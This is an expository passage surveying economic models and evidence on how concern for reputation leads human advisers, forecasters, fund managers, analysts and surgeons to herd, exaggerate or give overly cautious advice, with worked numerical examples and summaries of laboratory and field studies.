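Scharfstein and Stein's example can illustrate why an adviser might stand out on purpose. Suppose that able managers receive the same signal, A has invested, and B benefits only to the extent that the evaluator believes B is able and A is not. With a bad signal, B expects the evaluator to put the chance of this at 33% if he declines to invest and 19% if he copies A. With a good signal, he still does better by declining, at 24% against 20%, because agreeing with A would make the evaluator think it more likely that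 both are able. B therefore opposes A whatever his signal is, and his advice is as uninformative as if he always copied A.

B may also gain something from being one of two able managers. In the same example, he copies A if being the only able one is worth less than about 2.5 times as much as being one of two, and always opposes A if it is worth more than about 10.7 times as much. In between, he prefers to follow his own signal. Moderate rivalry can therefore make advisers more honest.

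Forecasting contests with a single winner also reward standing out. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) describes a contest in which a very large number of forecasters name a figure at the same time, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to the outcome. If several are exactly right, they share it.

In the earlier example, the forecaster's data suggest inflation of 4%, everyone expects 2%, and his best estimate is 3%. Forecasting slightly above 3% barely lowers his chance of being exactly right, because that chance peaks at 3% and is nearly flat around the peak. But his rivals' forecasts cluster around 2%, so a higher forecast means he would have to share the prize with fewer people, and this gain outweighs the small loss in accuracy.

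If all his rivals reported honestly, his best reply would be to announce 4%, as though he had never heard the common view. His rivals exaggerate too, however, which leaves more of them at the extremes and reduces the gain from going there. In equilibrium, each forecaster puts the following weight on his own data:

*C* = (√(*τ*² + 4*ντ*) − *τ*) / 2*ν*

Here *τ* is the precision (one divided by the variance) of his data, and *ν* is the precision of the common expectation. An honest forecaster would use a weight of *τ*/(*τ* + *ν*), which is always lower than the contest weight. If the two precisions are equal, the honest weight is 0.5 and the contest weight is 0.62, so in the contest he announces 3.24%. He would report 2.5% if he instead wanted a reputation for accurate data and the evaluator believed him to be honest.

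Taken at face value, the contest forecasts have an average squared error about 6% larger than that of honest forecasts. But a reader who knew the rules could work backwards from 3.24% to the forecaster's data and recover the honest estimate of 3%. In this model, a contest therefore distorts forecasts but preserves the information in them, whereas a concern for reputation leads to vague reports from which nobody can recover the details.

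The distortion is worst when forecasters know little. As their private information becomes worthless, honest forecasters would repeat the common expectation, but contestants spread their predictions across the whole range of outcomes that the public considers possible. They therefore appear to disagree, though none of them has any special knowledge.

Judging each forecaster by the size of his own error would remove the incentive to exaggerate. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, a forecaster judged this way does well to report his best estimate, if the evaluator commits to the rule in advance. They suggest that contests survive because the public has limited attention and remembers who came first more easily than how large each error was.

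Exaggeration can go unnoticed because honest forecasts already look like herding. If the common expectation is 2% inflation and the actual figure turns out to be 4%, honest forecasters who give equal weight to that expectation and their own data will have predicted 3% on average. This clustering may simply mean that forecasters used all the information they had, though commentators often take it as a sign that they were afraid to stand out.

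### What decides the direction

An adviser's knowledge of his own ability matters most when it is fairly accurate. In their 2000 comment, Ottaviani and Sørensen give each manager a private hint that he is either "promising" or "unpromising". Half of all managers are able, as before. A has invested, and B has a promising hint but a bad signal. If B disagrees with A, he can at best convince the evaluator that he is promising, but he also reveals that his signal conflicts with A's.

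If 60% of promising managers are able, disagreeing gives B an expected reputation of 55% when signals are independent and 43% when able managers share a signal. Copying gives him 50%, so he disagrees in the first case and copies in the second. If fewer than 55% of promising managers are able, B copies in both cases, and if more than 67% are, some informative disagreement remains in both. Dasgupta and Prat also find that the fund managers in their model still conform as long as they do not know their own ability very accurately.

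Experience can therefore make advisers bolder or more cautious. An adviser who learns how good he is from many separate tasks should be cautious at first and bolder later. Prendergast and Stole's manager starts bold and becomes cautious, because he keeps working on one project and has to defend his earlier decisions. An adviser's past record matters as well as his private knowledge. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts that decision makers with high reputations herd less, because they have more confidence in their own signals and can better withstand a bad outcome.

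That paper also predicts more herding when experts' information is highly correlated, as Scharfstein and Stein did. This holds when the evaluator judges each adviser's ability separately, but it can reverse when advisers compete to be the only able one. In the example where B gains only from being the sole able manager, he always opposed A when able managers shared a signal. If their signals were independent, he would follow his own. With a good signal, agreeing with A gives him a 23% chance of seeming to be the only able manager, compared with 18% for disagreeing. Correlation makes agreement evidence that both managers are able, which helps B if he is judged alone but hurts him if he has to beat A.

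Comparing advisers does not by itself make them honest or bold. In Dasgupta and Prat's model, trading honestly on one's own signal still can't be an equilibrium when fund managers are rewarded for their reputation relative to others. The prize structure matters more. A contest that rewards only the best forecaster encourages exaggeration, while an evaluator who forms a separate opinion of each adviser may encourage them to copy or contradict one another, depending on how much they know about themselves.

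## Why does safe advice protect a reputation?

Risky advice leaves an adviser's reputation unchanged on average, so caution isn't the better career move merely because nobody learns whether a rejected project would have succeeded. Holmstrom (1999) thought nobody had given a good reason why managers and firms should disagree about risk, and he derived one from career concerns. His reason depends on the difference between an adviser who is barely persuaded by a project and the typical adviser who endorses one.

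### The barely persuaded adviser

In one example, an organisation commits in advance to carry out any risky recommendation. Half of its projects are good and half of its advisers are able, but nobody knows which. Research on a project is informative 80% of the time if the adviser is able and 20% of the time if the adviser is weak. Otherwise it is pure noise. Advisers can't tell information from noise, so their confidence that a project is good always lies between 25% and 75%, with every value in that range equally likely.

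A success gains the organisation as much as a failure costs it. It therefore wants advisers to recommend every project that is more likely than not to succeed, which means a confidence cutoff of 50%. If they do, able and weak advisers each endorse half of the projects they see. The able advisers' projects succeed 70% of the time and the weak advisers' 55%, or 62.5% overall. The evaluator then revises an adviser's reputation as follows:

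- After a success, it rises to (0.5 × 0.7)/0.625 = 56%.
- After a failure, it falls to (0.5 × 0.3)/0.375 = 40%.
- After safe advice, it stays at 50%, because able and weak advisers give safe advice equally often.

The average adviser who recommends a project is 62.5% confident, so he expects a reputation of 0.625 × 56% + 0.375 × 40% = 50%. An adviser at the cutoff is only 50% confident and expects 0.5 × 56% + 0.5 × 40% = 48%. He would keep 50% by giving safe advice, so his career wedge is two percentage points. The general formula is

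career wedge = *ρ* − *cμ*₊ − (1 − *c*)*μ*₋

where *ρ* is his present reputation, *c* is the confidence cutoff, and *μ*₊ and *μ*₋ are his reputations after a success and a failure.

*Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking* (Chen, 2015) explains Holmstrom's result in the same way, saying that the market expects a risky project to do better than the manager at the threshold knows it will. If the evaluator could see that an adviser was only 50% confident, this gap in expectations would disappear, and in this example neither success nor failure would change the adviser's reputation. Asking the adviser how confident he is might not help, because he would be tempted to understate his confidence, much as forecasters avoided saying "strongly yes".

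Advisers need not be risk-averse for this to hold. An adviser with 75% confidence expects a reputation of 52% if he recommends the project, so he is better off doing that than giving safe advice.

### How much caution results

The adviser also has a financial stake in the project. Suppose a success is worth as much to him as 40 points of reputation, and a failure costs him the same amount. At a confidence of *c*, his expected financial gain from recommending the project is 0.4*c* − 0.4(1 − *c*). This is zero at 50%, so he gives safe advice to protect the two points of reputation. His cutoff becomes about 52.5%, where the expected financial gain is also worth two points.

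The adviser now declines a tenth of the projects he should recommend. The organisation loses only about 1% of the value it could have had, because those projects were barely worth doing. The loss grows quickly if he has less money at stake relative to his career.

| Financial gain or loss, in points of reputation | Confidence cutoff | Worthwhile projects declined | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 50.6% | 2.5% | Less than 0.1% |
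| 40 | 52.5% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 59.2% | 37% | 13% |
| 0 | 75% | All | All |

The last row describes an adviser who cares only about his reputation. If others recommend projects when they are more than 50% confident, he needs 62.5% confidence to break even. Once everyone applies that standard, the average confidence behind a recommendation rises to about 69%, which becomes the new break-even point. The standard keeps rising in this way until nobody recommends anything.

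These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate how cautious real advisers are. But they suggest that the wedge matters most for advisers with little direct stake in the result, unless the organisation offsets it, for example by compensating advisers after failures or reviewing their proposals confidentially.

### Advice that prevents its own evaluation

In the example above, safe advice left the adviser's reputation unchanged. It can also improve his reputation if the evaluator already had low expectations. In *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, Camara and Dupuis (2019) analyse advisers whose predictions affect how much anyone learns about the outcome. For instance, a referee who persuades a journal to reject an article makes it less likely that other researchers will discover its value.

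Another of their examples is a film critic reviewing the work of a little-known director. Suppose the film has a 40% chance of being good, and readers will see any film with at least that chance. The critic's impression is right 70% of the time, because 40% of critics are always right and the rest are guessing. He likes the film, which raises his own estimate to 61%. If readers take his review at face value, he faces this choice:

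- If he praises the film, readers see it and find out whether he was right. He expects a reputation of 35%.
- If he pans it, they stay at home. They think he was probably right, because they had low expectations to begin with, and his reputation rises from 40% to 44%.

The critic therefore pans a film that he thinks is probably good. If everyone were going to see it anyway, panning it would give him an expected reputation of only 22%, so he would give his honest opinion.

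The forecaster of the parliamentary bill could be honest at any prior between 30% and 70%. This critic's information is equally reliable, but because he can keep readers away from a film, he can be honest only between 50% and 70%. Readers who understand his motives learn nothing from his reviews of less promising films, so he can't credibly recommend a newcomer's good film. Camara and Dupuis call this a barrier to entry.

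A second critic can help. If one critic pans the film and another praises it, readers are back at 40% and go to see it. A critic who likes the film and expects the other to be honest now expects 35% from praising it and 30% from panning it, so he praises it. But a second critic can also make matters worse. If one bad review isn't enough to keep readers away, a lone critic can't avoid being tested, but two critics may be able to avoid it by both panning the film.

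### Does a better reputation make an adviser more cautious?

A critic with a better reputation may be less credible because readers are more likely to act on what he writes. Suppose a film has a 45% chance of being good, and readers will see anything with at least a 25% chance. A bad review from a critic who is right 60% of the time lowers their estimate to 35%. They still go, so he reports honestly because he can expect to be found out if he lies. A bad review from a critic who is right 80% of the time lowers their estimate to 17%, so they stay at home and don't find out whether he was right. He would pan the film even if he liked it and thought it had a 77% chance of being good. Camara and Dupuis call this the guru effect. In their main model, it arises only when the audience starts out pessimistic but would still try something that is more likely to be bad than good.

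Lukyanov and Vlasova offer another reason why senior advisers might give cautious advice. In their model, an adviser with no bonus for success breaks even when his confidence equals the loss from a failure divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a success. In the first example, a failure lowers his reputation by 10 points and a success raises it by 6, so he needs 10/16 = 62.5%. If he starts with a reputation of 90% and the success rates are the same, a success raises it by only 2.0 points, because the evaluator already expects him to succeed. A failure lowers it by 4.3 points, so he needs 68.5%.

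In the paper's model, advisers become more cautious as their reputation rises only if the damage from failure grows relative to the benefit of success. The paper also suggests that senior advisers are more cautious because clients follow their advice more often, which makes their failures more visible. This can't explain their caution in the model, because their successes become more visible in the same proportion and the effect cancels out. In one of the paper's examples, success becomes more valuable as reputation rises, and the senior adviser takes more risks.

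Even when failure hurts a reputation more than success helps it, both effects may be too small to matter to a very well-regarded adviser. This happens in the first example if only the starting reputation is raised high enough, with the financial stake still at 40 points.

| Starting reputation | Career wedge at a 50% cutoff | Resulting confidence cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points | 50.4% |
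| 50% | 2.0 points | 52.5% |
| 65% | 2.2 points | 52.8% |
| 90% | 1.2 points | 51.5% |

Advisers are most cautious when their reputation is about 65%. Above that, caution declines because an evaluator who is nearly certain of an adviser's ability hardly changes his mind after one failure. Caution would keep rising only if senior advisers valued each point of reputation more than junior ones do.

Lukyanov and Vlasova predict that senior advisers will recommend risky options less often and succeed more often when they do. A higher success rate alone would be weak evidence of caution, since senior advisers may be better at their jobs. A researcher would also need to know whether these advisers rejected projects that deserved to go ahead.

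### When cheaper projects reduce advice

In *Endogenous Vindication*, Lukyanov and Vlasova find that whether making a project cheaper encourages advisers to recommend it depends on which cost falls. In their model, a client needs an expert's certificate before starting a project, as when an engineer must approve a design change. The client then chooses how much effort to put into the work. The project succeeds only if the design is sound and the client carries it out well.

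If the fixed cost of starting falls, the client works as hard as before and the project is worth more, so the engineer is at least as willing to certify it. If effort becomes easier, the client works harder, which makes success more likely but also makes a failure harder to blame on poor execution.

Suppose able engineers are right about a design 90% of the time and weak ones 60%, and an engineer's reputation, meaning the perceived chance that he is able, starts at 50%. If the client puts in enough effort for a sound design to succeed 40% of the time, success raises the engineer's reputation to 60% and failure lowers it to 46%. If more effort raises a sound design's chance of success to 80%, success still raises his reputation to 60%, but failure lowers it to 35%.

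The engineer expects a reputation of 50% in both cases. There is no career wedge, because every certificate reflects the same confidence and so the evaluator does not judge him by an average across different confidence levels. He withholds a certificate only if he is risk-averse about his future income. For example, if his payoff were the square root of his reputation, the test would reduce his expected payoff by about four times as much when the client works harder.

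Lukyanov and Vlasova construct cases in which this deterrent is strong enough to silence the engineer permanently, even though he would have certified the same project if effort had been more burdensome. They show that this can happen when career concerns and risk aversion are strong enough, but their cases are little evidence of how often it does. If the public occasionally receives reports on the engineer's routine work, it eventually learns how able he is. An able engineer then starts certifying projects again, but his clients have lost time.

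### When caution looks like weakness

The career wedge depends on how often able and weak advisers each recommend caution. In the first example they do so equally often, because half of the projects are good. If 60% are good and the efficient cutoff is still 50%, able advisers endorse 73% of projects and weak ones 71%. Safe advice is then a slight sign that an adviser is weak, and it lowers his reputation to 47.7%. An adviser at the cutoff expects a reputation of 49.3% if he recommends the project, so his career concerns make him slightly too bold. If only 40% of projects are good, he expects a reputation of 50.9% from safe advice and 45.8% from risky advice, and the wedge grows to five points.

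The way ability affects projects also matters. *Managerial career concerns and investments in information*, by Milbourn, Shockley and Thakor, assumes that a manager's ability determines how likely he is to have a good project available. The manager doesn't know his own ability and is not risk-averse. He chooses projects efficiently, but career concerns distort how much he investigates them beforehand.

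The career wedge also depends on the adviser knowing no more about his ability than the evaluator does. Chen shows that if he does know his ability, he always recommends too much risk. She considers choices such as a surgeon's between a drug with familiar effects and an operation whose success depends partly on his skill. Choosing the drug then suggests that he lacks confidence in his skill.

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose half of surgeons are skilled, and each knows his own skill and the chance *s* that an operation would succeed. These chances average two thirds for skilled surgeons and one third for unskilled ones, with densities 2*s* and 2(1 − *s*). If everyone operates whenever the chance is above 50%, skilled surgeons operate on 75% of their patients and unskilled surgeons on 25%. The evaluator, who sees neither the surgeon's skill nor the chance of success, draws these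 conclusions:

| Treatment and result | Surgeon's reputation |
|---|---|
| Drug | 25% |
| Operation fails | 67% |
| Operation succeeds | 78% |

Even a failed operation is better for the surgeon's reputation than the drug. If he also gains 40 points from a success and loses 40 from a failure, he operates whenever the chance of success is above about 5%. The threshold is this low because skill makes such a large difference in this example, but Chen proves that a failed risky choice leaves a better reputation than a safe one whenever higher chances of success are increasingly typical of able people. Even an adviser who is risk-averse about his reputation then has a reputational reason to take the risk, because his reputation will be better whether the risky choice succeeds or fails.

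According to Chen, if the evaluator could check the project's quality, an adviser who doesn't know his own ability would reveal that quality and choose efficiently, but one who does know would still take too much risk.

Chen considers it plausible that neither adviser nor employer knows how able the adviser is in organisations that monitor and evaluate their staff closely. A self-employed adviser probably knows more about his own ability than the market does, and experience may give any adviser such private knowledge.

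The concern for reputation that keeps an adviser from recommending a good project can also keep him from stopping a bad one, even when stopping is the prudent choice for the client. Halac and Kremer (2018), in *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, study a manager who learns privately how a project is going and may delay quitting because quitting would mean admitting failure. A banker may renew a bad loan for this reason.

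## Do people give distorted advice when their reputation is at stake?

The most direct evidence that people hide information to protect a reputation comes from a laboratory experiment with coloured balls. In a laboratory, researchers decide what an adviser knows, so they can see whether he reports it. They cannot do this with fund managers or surgeons, so studies of real professions leave more room for other explanations, although the stakes are much higher.

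### An experiment with coloured balls

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2023), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, turned the two-outcome forecasting game into an experiment at Bocconi University in Milan. They used urns of ten balls. Each ball had an outer shell and a hidden core, each of which was blue or orange. The adviser saw only the shell and had to forecast the color of the core.

Half the time, the ball came from an informative urn, in which every shell matched its core. Otherwise it came from an uninformative urn, in which half the shells were blue and half were orange, regardless of the core's color. The shell therefore matched the core 75% of the time. The urn represented the adviser's ability, and neither the adviser nor the evaluator knew which urn the ball came from.

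The adviser reported a colour. The evaluator saw the report and the core, then estimated the chance that the ball had come from the informative urn. This estimate was the adviser's reputation and set his pay, so an estimate of 60% earned him 60 cents for the round. A scoring rule gave evaluators a reason to state their honest estimates.

To keep the task simple, the researchers required advisers to report blue whenever they saw a blue shell, so advisers could lie only about an orange shell. Each adviser chose in advance whether to report honestly or always report blue.

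Six of the ten cores were blue in some rounds, and eight were blue in others. Honest reporting can be an equilibrium only if the adviser's information is at least as accurate as the prior is strong, so it could be one at a prior of 60% but not at 80%. This table shows the adviser's expected reputation if the evaluator takes reports at face value.

| After an orange shell | 60% of cores are blue | 80% of cores are blue |
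|---|---|---|
| Chance that the core is blue | 33% | 57% |
| Expected reputation if he reports orange | 44% | 29% |
| Expected reputation if he reports blue | 22% | 38% |
| Honest plans in the experiment | 49% | 37% |

Ninety-four people took part, half as advisers and half as evaluators. They played 64 rounds with changing partners, in four blocks of 16, and the prior changed from block to block. The results in the last row come from the second block at each prior, when the players had some experience.

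As the theory predicts, advisers were more honest when the outcome was harder to foresee, and the 12-point difference is statistically significant at the 1% level. But the amount of honesty didn't match the theory at either prior. About half of the plans were dishonest at the 60% prior, where honesty could have been an equilibrium, and more than a third were honest at the 80% prior, where the only equilibrium is to report blue every time.

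The averages also conceal how differently people behaved. Meloso and colleagues sorted the advisers into groups by their choices:

- 41% mostly chose to report blue at both priors.
- 30% mostly chose honesty at both priors, even though it cost them money at 80%.
- 15% were mostly honest at 60% and mostly dishonest at 80%, as the theory predicts.

The remaining advisers fitted no clear pattern. The consistently honest group may have disliked lying, a motive the basic theory leaves out. With practice, advisers became less honest at a prior of 80%, where the share of honest plans fell from 44% in the first block to 37% in the second. At a prior of 60%, the share did not change significantly.

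Each adviser worked alone, no client acted on his report, and nobody could sue him, so copying, concern for clients and fear of lawsuits can't explain the results. But the experiment can't fully separate concern for reputation from a wish to be right, because an adviser who enjoyed naming the correct colour would also switch from orange to blue when the prior rose to 80%. It also can't show whether advisers favour safe options, because the evaluator always saw the core.

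### Evaluators who mistook accuracy for honesty

When an evaluator sees a blue report, he has to consider whether the adviser saw a blue shell. If many advisers report blue whatever they saw, a wrong blue report is weak evidence against the adviser who made it. Advisers lied more often at a prior of 80%, so evaluators should have been more forgiving of wrong blue reports there, but they were harsher.

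| Prior | Core after a blue report | Average estimate of the adviser's reputation | Correct estimate, given how advisers behaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Blue | 54% | 57% |
| 60% | Orange | 35% | 40% |
| 80% | Blue | 56% | 55% |
| 80% | Orange | 30% | 44% |

The typical evaluator's estimates suggest a belief that advisers were honest 50% of the time at a prior of 60%, and 65% of the time at a prior of 80%. Advisers were actually honest less often at the higher prior. Meloso and colleagues could reproduce this mistake by assuming that evaluators treated an accurate report as a sign of honesty. An adviser who always reports blue is right 80% of the time when 80% of cores are blue, so evaluators who reason this way will trust him more at high priors, where he has the most reason to lie.

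The evaluators responsible for this pattern had trouble working out how other people's incentives had changed. They weren't confused about probability in general, since they gave almost exactly the right answers after orange reports, which only an honest adviser could make.

The evaluators' mistake also made lying less profitable. At a prior of 80%, an adviser who had seen an orange shell gained about 10 points of reputation by reporting blue, but would have gained about 22 if evaluators had correctly allowed for the advisers' dishonesty. At a prior of 60%, honesty was better by only about 2 points, or 2 cents a round, so advisers who lied lost almost nothing.

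### Replacing the evaluators with computers

Advisers at the 60% prior may have lied because they didn't understand the game, or because they didn't expect the evaluator to believe them. To find out, Meloso and colleagues recruited another 95 people as advisers and replaced the evaluators with computers.

In one version, with 47 of these people, the computer treated every report as honest. The share of honest plans at the 60% prior rose to about 66%. At the 80% prior, where lying still paid, the share was 34%, statistically indistinguishable from the share with human evaluators. So most people could work out that honesty paid when it clearly did.

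In the other version, the computer started with no assumption about how many advisers were honest and updated its estimate from the reports it received. Advisers then behaved much as they had with human evaluators: 47% of their plans were honest at the 60% prior and 37% at the 80% prior. At the 60% prior, honesty benefits an adviser only if the evaluator believes that more than 57% of advisers are honest. Early advisers were honest only about half the time, so the computers received little evidence that would raise their estimates, and later advisers had little reason to be honest.

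The versions probably differed in more than trust. With human evaluators, an adviser's reputation averaged 15% after a wrong orange report and 35% after a wrong blue one, so someone who disliked risk might have preferred blue. The trusting computer cut his reputation to zero after any wrong report, so blue no longer offered this protection. Risk aversion should have mattered little with only cents at stake in each round, but it may explain some of the lying at the 60% prior.

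### Why similar advice proves little

Outside the laboratory, researchers see the advice but not the information behind it. Two analysts who give the same earnings forecast may be protecting their reputations, but they may also have read the same company report, or one may trust the other's judgment. A cautious adviser may be afraid of being sued rather than of losing reputation.

Two changes would help to tell these reasons apart. A researcher could make the advice anonymous, or give the adviser a secure job.

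| Reason for similar or cautious advice | If the advice were anonymous | If the adviser's job were secure |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information | No change | No change |
| Sincere copying, as in a cascade | No change | No change |
| Fear of losing the client's money | No change | No change |
| Fear of a lawsuit | Weakens | Mostly remains |
| Concern for reputation | Weakens | Weakens |

Researchers can rarely make either change, so they often compare young advisers with older ones, whose positions tend to be more secure. But older advisers usually know more as well. Suppose an experienced analyst's data are as reliable as the consensus forecast, a beginner's data are half as reliable, and both sets of data point to earnings 12 cents above the consensus. If both analysts are honest, the experienced one forecasts 6 cents above the consensus and the beginner only 4, so the beginner looks timid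 even though he reported what he believes.

In *Who Herds?*, Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) found a way to test analysts' forecasts for herding without knowing what information the analysts had. They defined herding as moving a forecast away from one's best estimate and towards the consensus of earlier analysts. Suppose the consensus is $1.00 a share, an analyst's honest estimate is $1.10, and actual earnings are equally likely to fall above or below $1.10.

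- If he reports $1.10, actual earnings should exceed his forecast half the time.
- If he herds and reports $1.05, they should exceed it more than half the time.
- If he exaggerates and reports $1.15, they should exceed it less than half the time.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to forecasts below the consensus. Averaging the two cases largely cancels out errors that affect all analysts alike, such as general optimism or an unexpected recession. Shared information doesn't invalidate the test either, because an honest forecast passes it no matter how many other analysts have read the same report.

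Bernhardt and his colleagues found that analysts move too far from the consensus in the direction of their own information. This anti-herding is strong evidence against the view that analysts' published numbers generally stay close to the consensus.

The test doesn't show why analysts overshoot. They might exaggerate to attract attention, as in the forecasting contests described earlier, or sincerely overrate their own data. The test also can't detect information that analysts leave out, as advisers do in the theory of reputational cheap talk.

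### Who loses a job for standing out?

Employment records can show whether employers punish unconventional advisers, which would give advisers a reason to conform. Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, studied 453 managers who each ran an American growth or growth and income fund alone at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. Fund managers invest rather than advise, but like advisers, they have private information and employers who judge them by results.

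Chevalier and Ellison counted a manager as terminated if he lost his fund and, a year later, either ran no fund or ran less money than before. This happened in 15.5% of 1,320 yearly observations. Some managers may have left by choice, but those who left the industry had the worst average returns beforehand, and only four of them were over 60.

Poor returns raised the risk of losing their position most for young managers. A manager of the average age, 44, was about 7 percentage points more likely to lose his position if his risk-adjusted return was ten percentage points worse than average. For a manager ten years younger, the increase was 14 points.

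Young managers also had more to lose from trailing the market than they had to gain from beating it. Among managers under 45, each percentage point below the market raised the chance of termination by about 1.7 points, while each point above it lowered the chance by only 0.3. If a young manager took a gamble with an even chance of finishing five points above or below the market, finishing below would raise his chance of termination by 8.6 points and finishing above would lower it by 1.6, for an average increase of 3.5 points. For older managers, the effects of trailing and beating the market did not differ significantly.

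They then asked whether managers with the same returns fared differently if their portfolios were unusual. The next table shows the estimated effect, in percentage points, of holding a portfolio one standard deviation less conventional than average. Fund-specific risk means swings in a fund's return that market movements do not explain.

| Manager | Unusual mix of industries | Unusual level of fund-specific risk |
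|---|---|---|
| Age 35, trails the market | +4.5 | +5.5 |
| Age 35, beats the market | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Age 45, trails the market | +2.7 | +2.0 |
| Age 45, beats the market | +0.4 | −2.2 |

Only the two effects for young managers who trailed the market and the 2.7-point effect for older ones are statistically significant. Choosing an unusual mix of industries may have hurt young managers even when it succeeded, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. Results for a third kind of boldness, betting on the direction of the whole market, are mostly insignificant.

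As these penalties would suggest, younger managers took less fund-specific risk and held portfolios closer to those of similar funds. The incentives to avoid trailing the market and to resemble other funds conflict slightly, because a manager who simply tracks the market will take unusually little fund-specific risk compared with his peers.

Shared information could explain why managers hold similar portfolios, but not why companies were more likely to drop a manager with an unusual portfolio than one with the same returns and a conventional portfolio. The poor returns came mostly before the manager left, so the disruption of replacing him wasn't the main cause. In 109 cases where Chevalier and Ellison knew the month of departure, annualised returns averaged −6.1% before the manager left and −0.5% afterwards.

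Still, employers may have penalised unusual portfolios for reasons other than doubts about ability. A company that sells a growth fund has led customers to expect a certain style of investment, and they may object if the manager does something else. Jeff Vinik left Fidelity's Magellan fund in 1996 after heavy press criticism of his large holdings in technology shares and his later move into cash and bonds, although the fund had beaten 80% of growth funds in 1995. Companies may also dismiss managers to please investors, and older managers may be harder to remove. Young managers have the same reason to be conventional whatever causes the penalty, but it supports the theory of reputational herding only if it comes from judgements about ability.

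Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found a similar pattern among analysts who forecast company earnings. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs after forecasts that departed from the consensus, even when accuracy was the same. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised their forecasts more often.

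Analysts who publish late may be waiting to copy others, or they may be slow to gather information. The penalty for boldness is therefore better evidence of a reputational motive than the cautious forecasts themselves. But researchers in this field often treat disappearance from a forecasting database as a failed career, and some analysts disappear because they take jobs at investment firms. Those analysts forecast about as accurately as the ones who stay.

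Hong and colleagues' results are compatible with the finding that analysts exaggerate. Hong and colleagues compared inexperienced analysts with experienced ones, while Bernhardt and his colleagues compared forecasts with what happened. Both results would hold if analysts in general exaggerated and beginners exaggerated less. A penalty for boldness would then make beginners' published numbers more accurate than they would otherwise be.

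Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had more experience, a better record of accuracy or a larger employer, and less likely if they followed many industries. Bold forecasts were also more accurate than those near the consensus.

Clement and Tse consider this pattern consistent with theories that link boldness to career concerns and ability. A good record can protect an analyst if a bold forecast fails, but it also suggests that he has better information. An analyst who covers many industries probably has less to add to the consensus in any of them. If bold forecasts are more accurate, the difference between bold and timid analysts must come at least partly from what they know.

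### Bold forecasts that are less accurate

Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, studied about two decades of *Business Week*'s annual survey, in which dozens of economists predicted the next year's unemployment, output and other figures. He found that as forecasters became older and more established, their predictions became more radical and their accuracy declined significantly. Better information can't explain the more radical predictions, since they came with lower accuracy.

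Lamont concluded that reputation affects what forecasters publish. He told The University of Chicago Magazine that forecasters are paid for how much they improve their firm's image or bring in clients. A forecast that attracts attention may serve those goals better than an accurate one, and a mistake may do less harm to an established forecaster.

Young forecasters in Lamont's data stayed close to their peers, as young fund managers and analysts did. Prendergast and Stole's model, in which people start out too bold and later become too cautious, fits this evidence poorly, perhaps because forecasters start afresh each year and have no old project to defend. Older forecasters became less accurate, which shouldn't have happened if they had only grown more confident in a real talent.

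*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated Lamont's analysis with forecasts from another survey, collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and contradicted his findings. The paper argues that a difference in method between the two surveys can explain both results.

Unlike the other survey, the Philadelphia survey does not publish forecasters' names beside their individual predictions. If anonymity explains the disagreement, it supports Lamont's view, because a radical forecast can't improve a forecaster's public reputation when nobody knows who made it. But the comparison is imperfect, because the surveys may attract different people and a forecaster may send both the same numbers to save time.

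An adviser's employer may affect his advice as much as his age does. Mitchell and Pearce studied interest rate and exchange rate forecasts by economists on a *Wall Street Journal* panel. Their tests were consistent with independent forecasters making more radical predictions than those who worked for financial institutions. An independent forecaster has to attract clients, so he may gain more from being noticed. Better information is unlikely to explain the difference, because most of the panel were no more accurate than a random walk model, which in its simplest form predicts that a rate will stay the same.

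Forecasters also differ for reasons other than reputation. Exchange rate forecasters, for example, tend to predict outcomes that would benefit their employers. A bank economist and an independent one may therefore disagree because their employers have different interests, even if both care equally about looking competent.

The same person may also become bolder after falling behind. Yin and Zhang, in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, used data from 1991 to 2007 to study analysts competing for promotion within their firms and for places on a published list of "All-Stars". Analysts who were behind partway through a competition period were more likely than those who were ahead to make their later forecasts bolder. The effect was stronger near the end of the period and among inexperienced analysts.

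Inexperienced analysts can have reasons both to herd and to make bolder forecasts after a poor start, so the two findings need not conflict. While a beginner's position is comfortable, an unusual forecast puts it at risk. Once he is likely to lose the contest, staying near the consensus guarantees that he will, so a gamble becomes more attractive. A long-standing difference in knowledge between beginners and veterans would not by itself explain this shift. But the analysts who fell behind may have learned that their methods were failing and changed them, which could also move their forecasts away from the consensus.

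### Caution among surgeons and officials

The studies of forecasters reveal little about whether advisers favour safe options, because everyone eventually learns a company's earnings or the unemployment rate, whatever the forecaster predicted. Surgeons are a better test because deaths after an operation count against a surgeon's record, while deaths among patients he declined to operate on do not.

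In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on deaths after heart bypass surgery. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see things that the adjustment misses. Suppose the official formula gives a patient a 3% risk of dying in surgery, but the surgeon puts the risk at 9% because the patient is frail. The operation could still be the patient's best chance, but the surgeon should expect it to hurt his adjusted record, while refusing would leave the record unchanged. This puts him in much the same position as the barely persuaded adviser.

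*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in these two states with similar patients elsewhere, before and after the report cards appeared. Surgery shifted towards healthier patients, and hospitals and patients became better matched. But overall, spending on care rose and health outcomes worsened, particularly among sicker patients.

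The researchers studied heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery. This mattered because a hospital can lower the death rate among its surgical patients just by turning away the sickest. The comparison with other states rules out national changes in medicine as the cause. It also makes a general fear of lawsuits or a fixed dislike of risk an unlikely explanation, since neither would suddenly change in these two states when the report cards appeared.

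The evidence can't show exactly whose reputation was at stake. Surgeons may have worried about their careers, while hospitals may have worried about losing patients and income. The result also doesn't depend on reputation in the strict sense of beliefs about ability, because a hospital that rewarded doctors for a low published death rate would create the same incentive.

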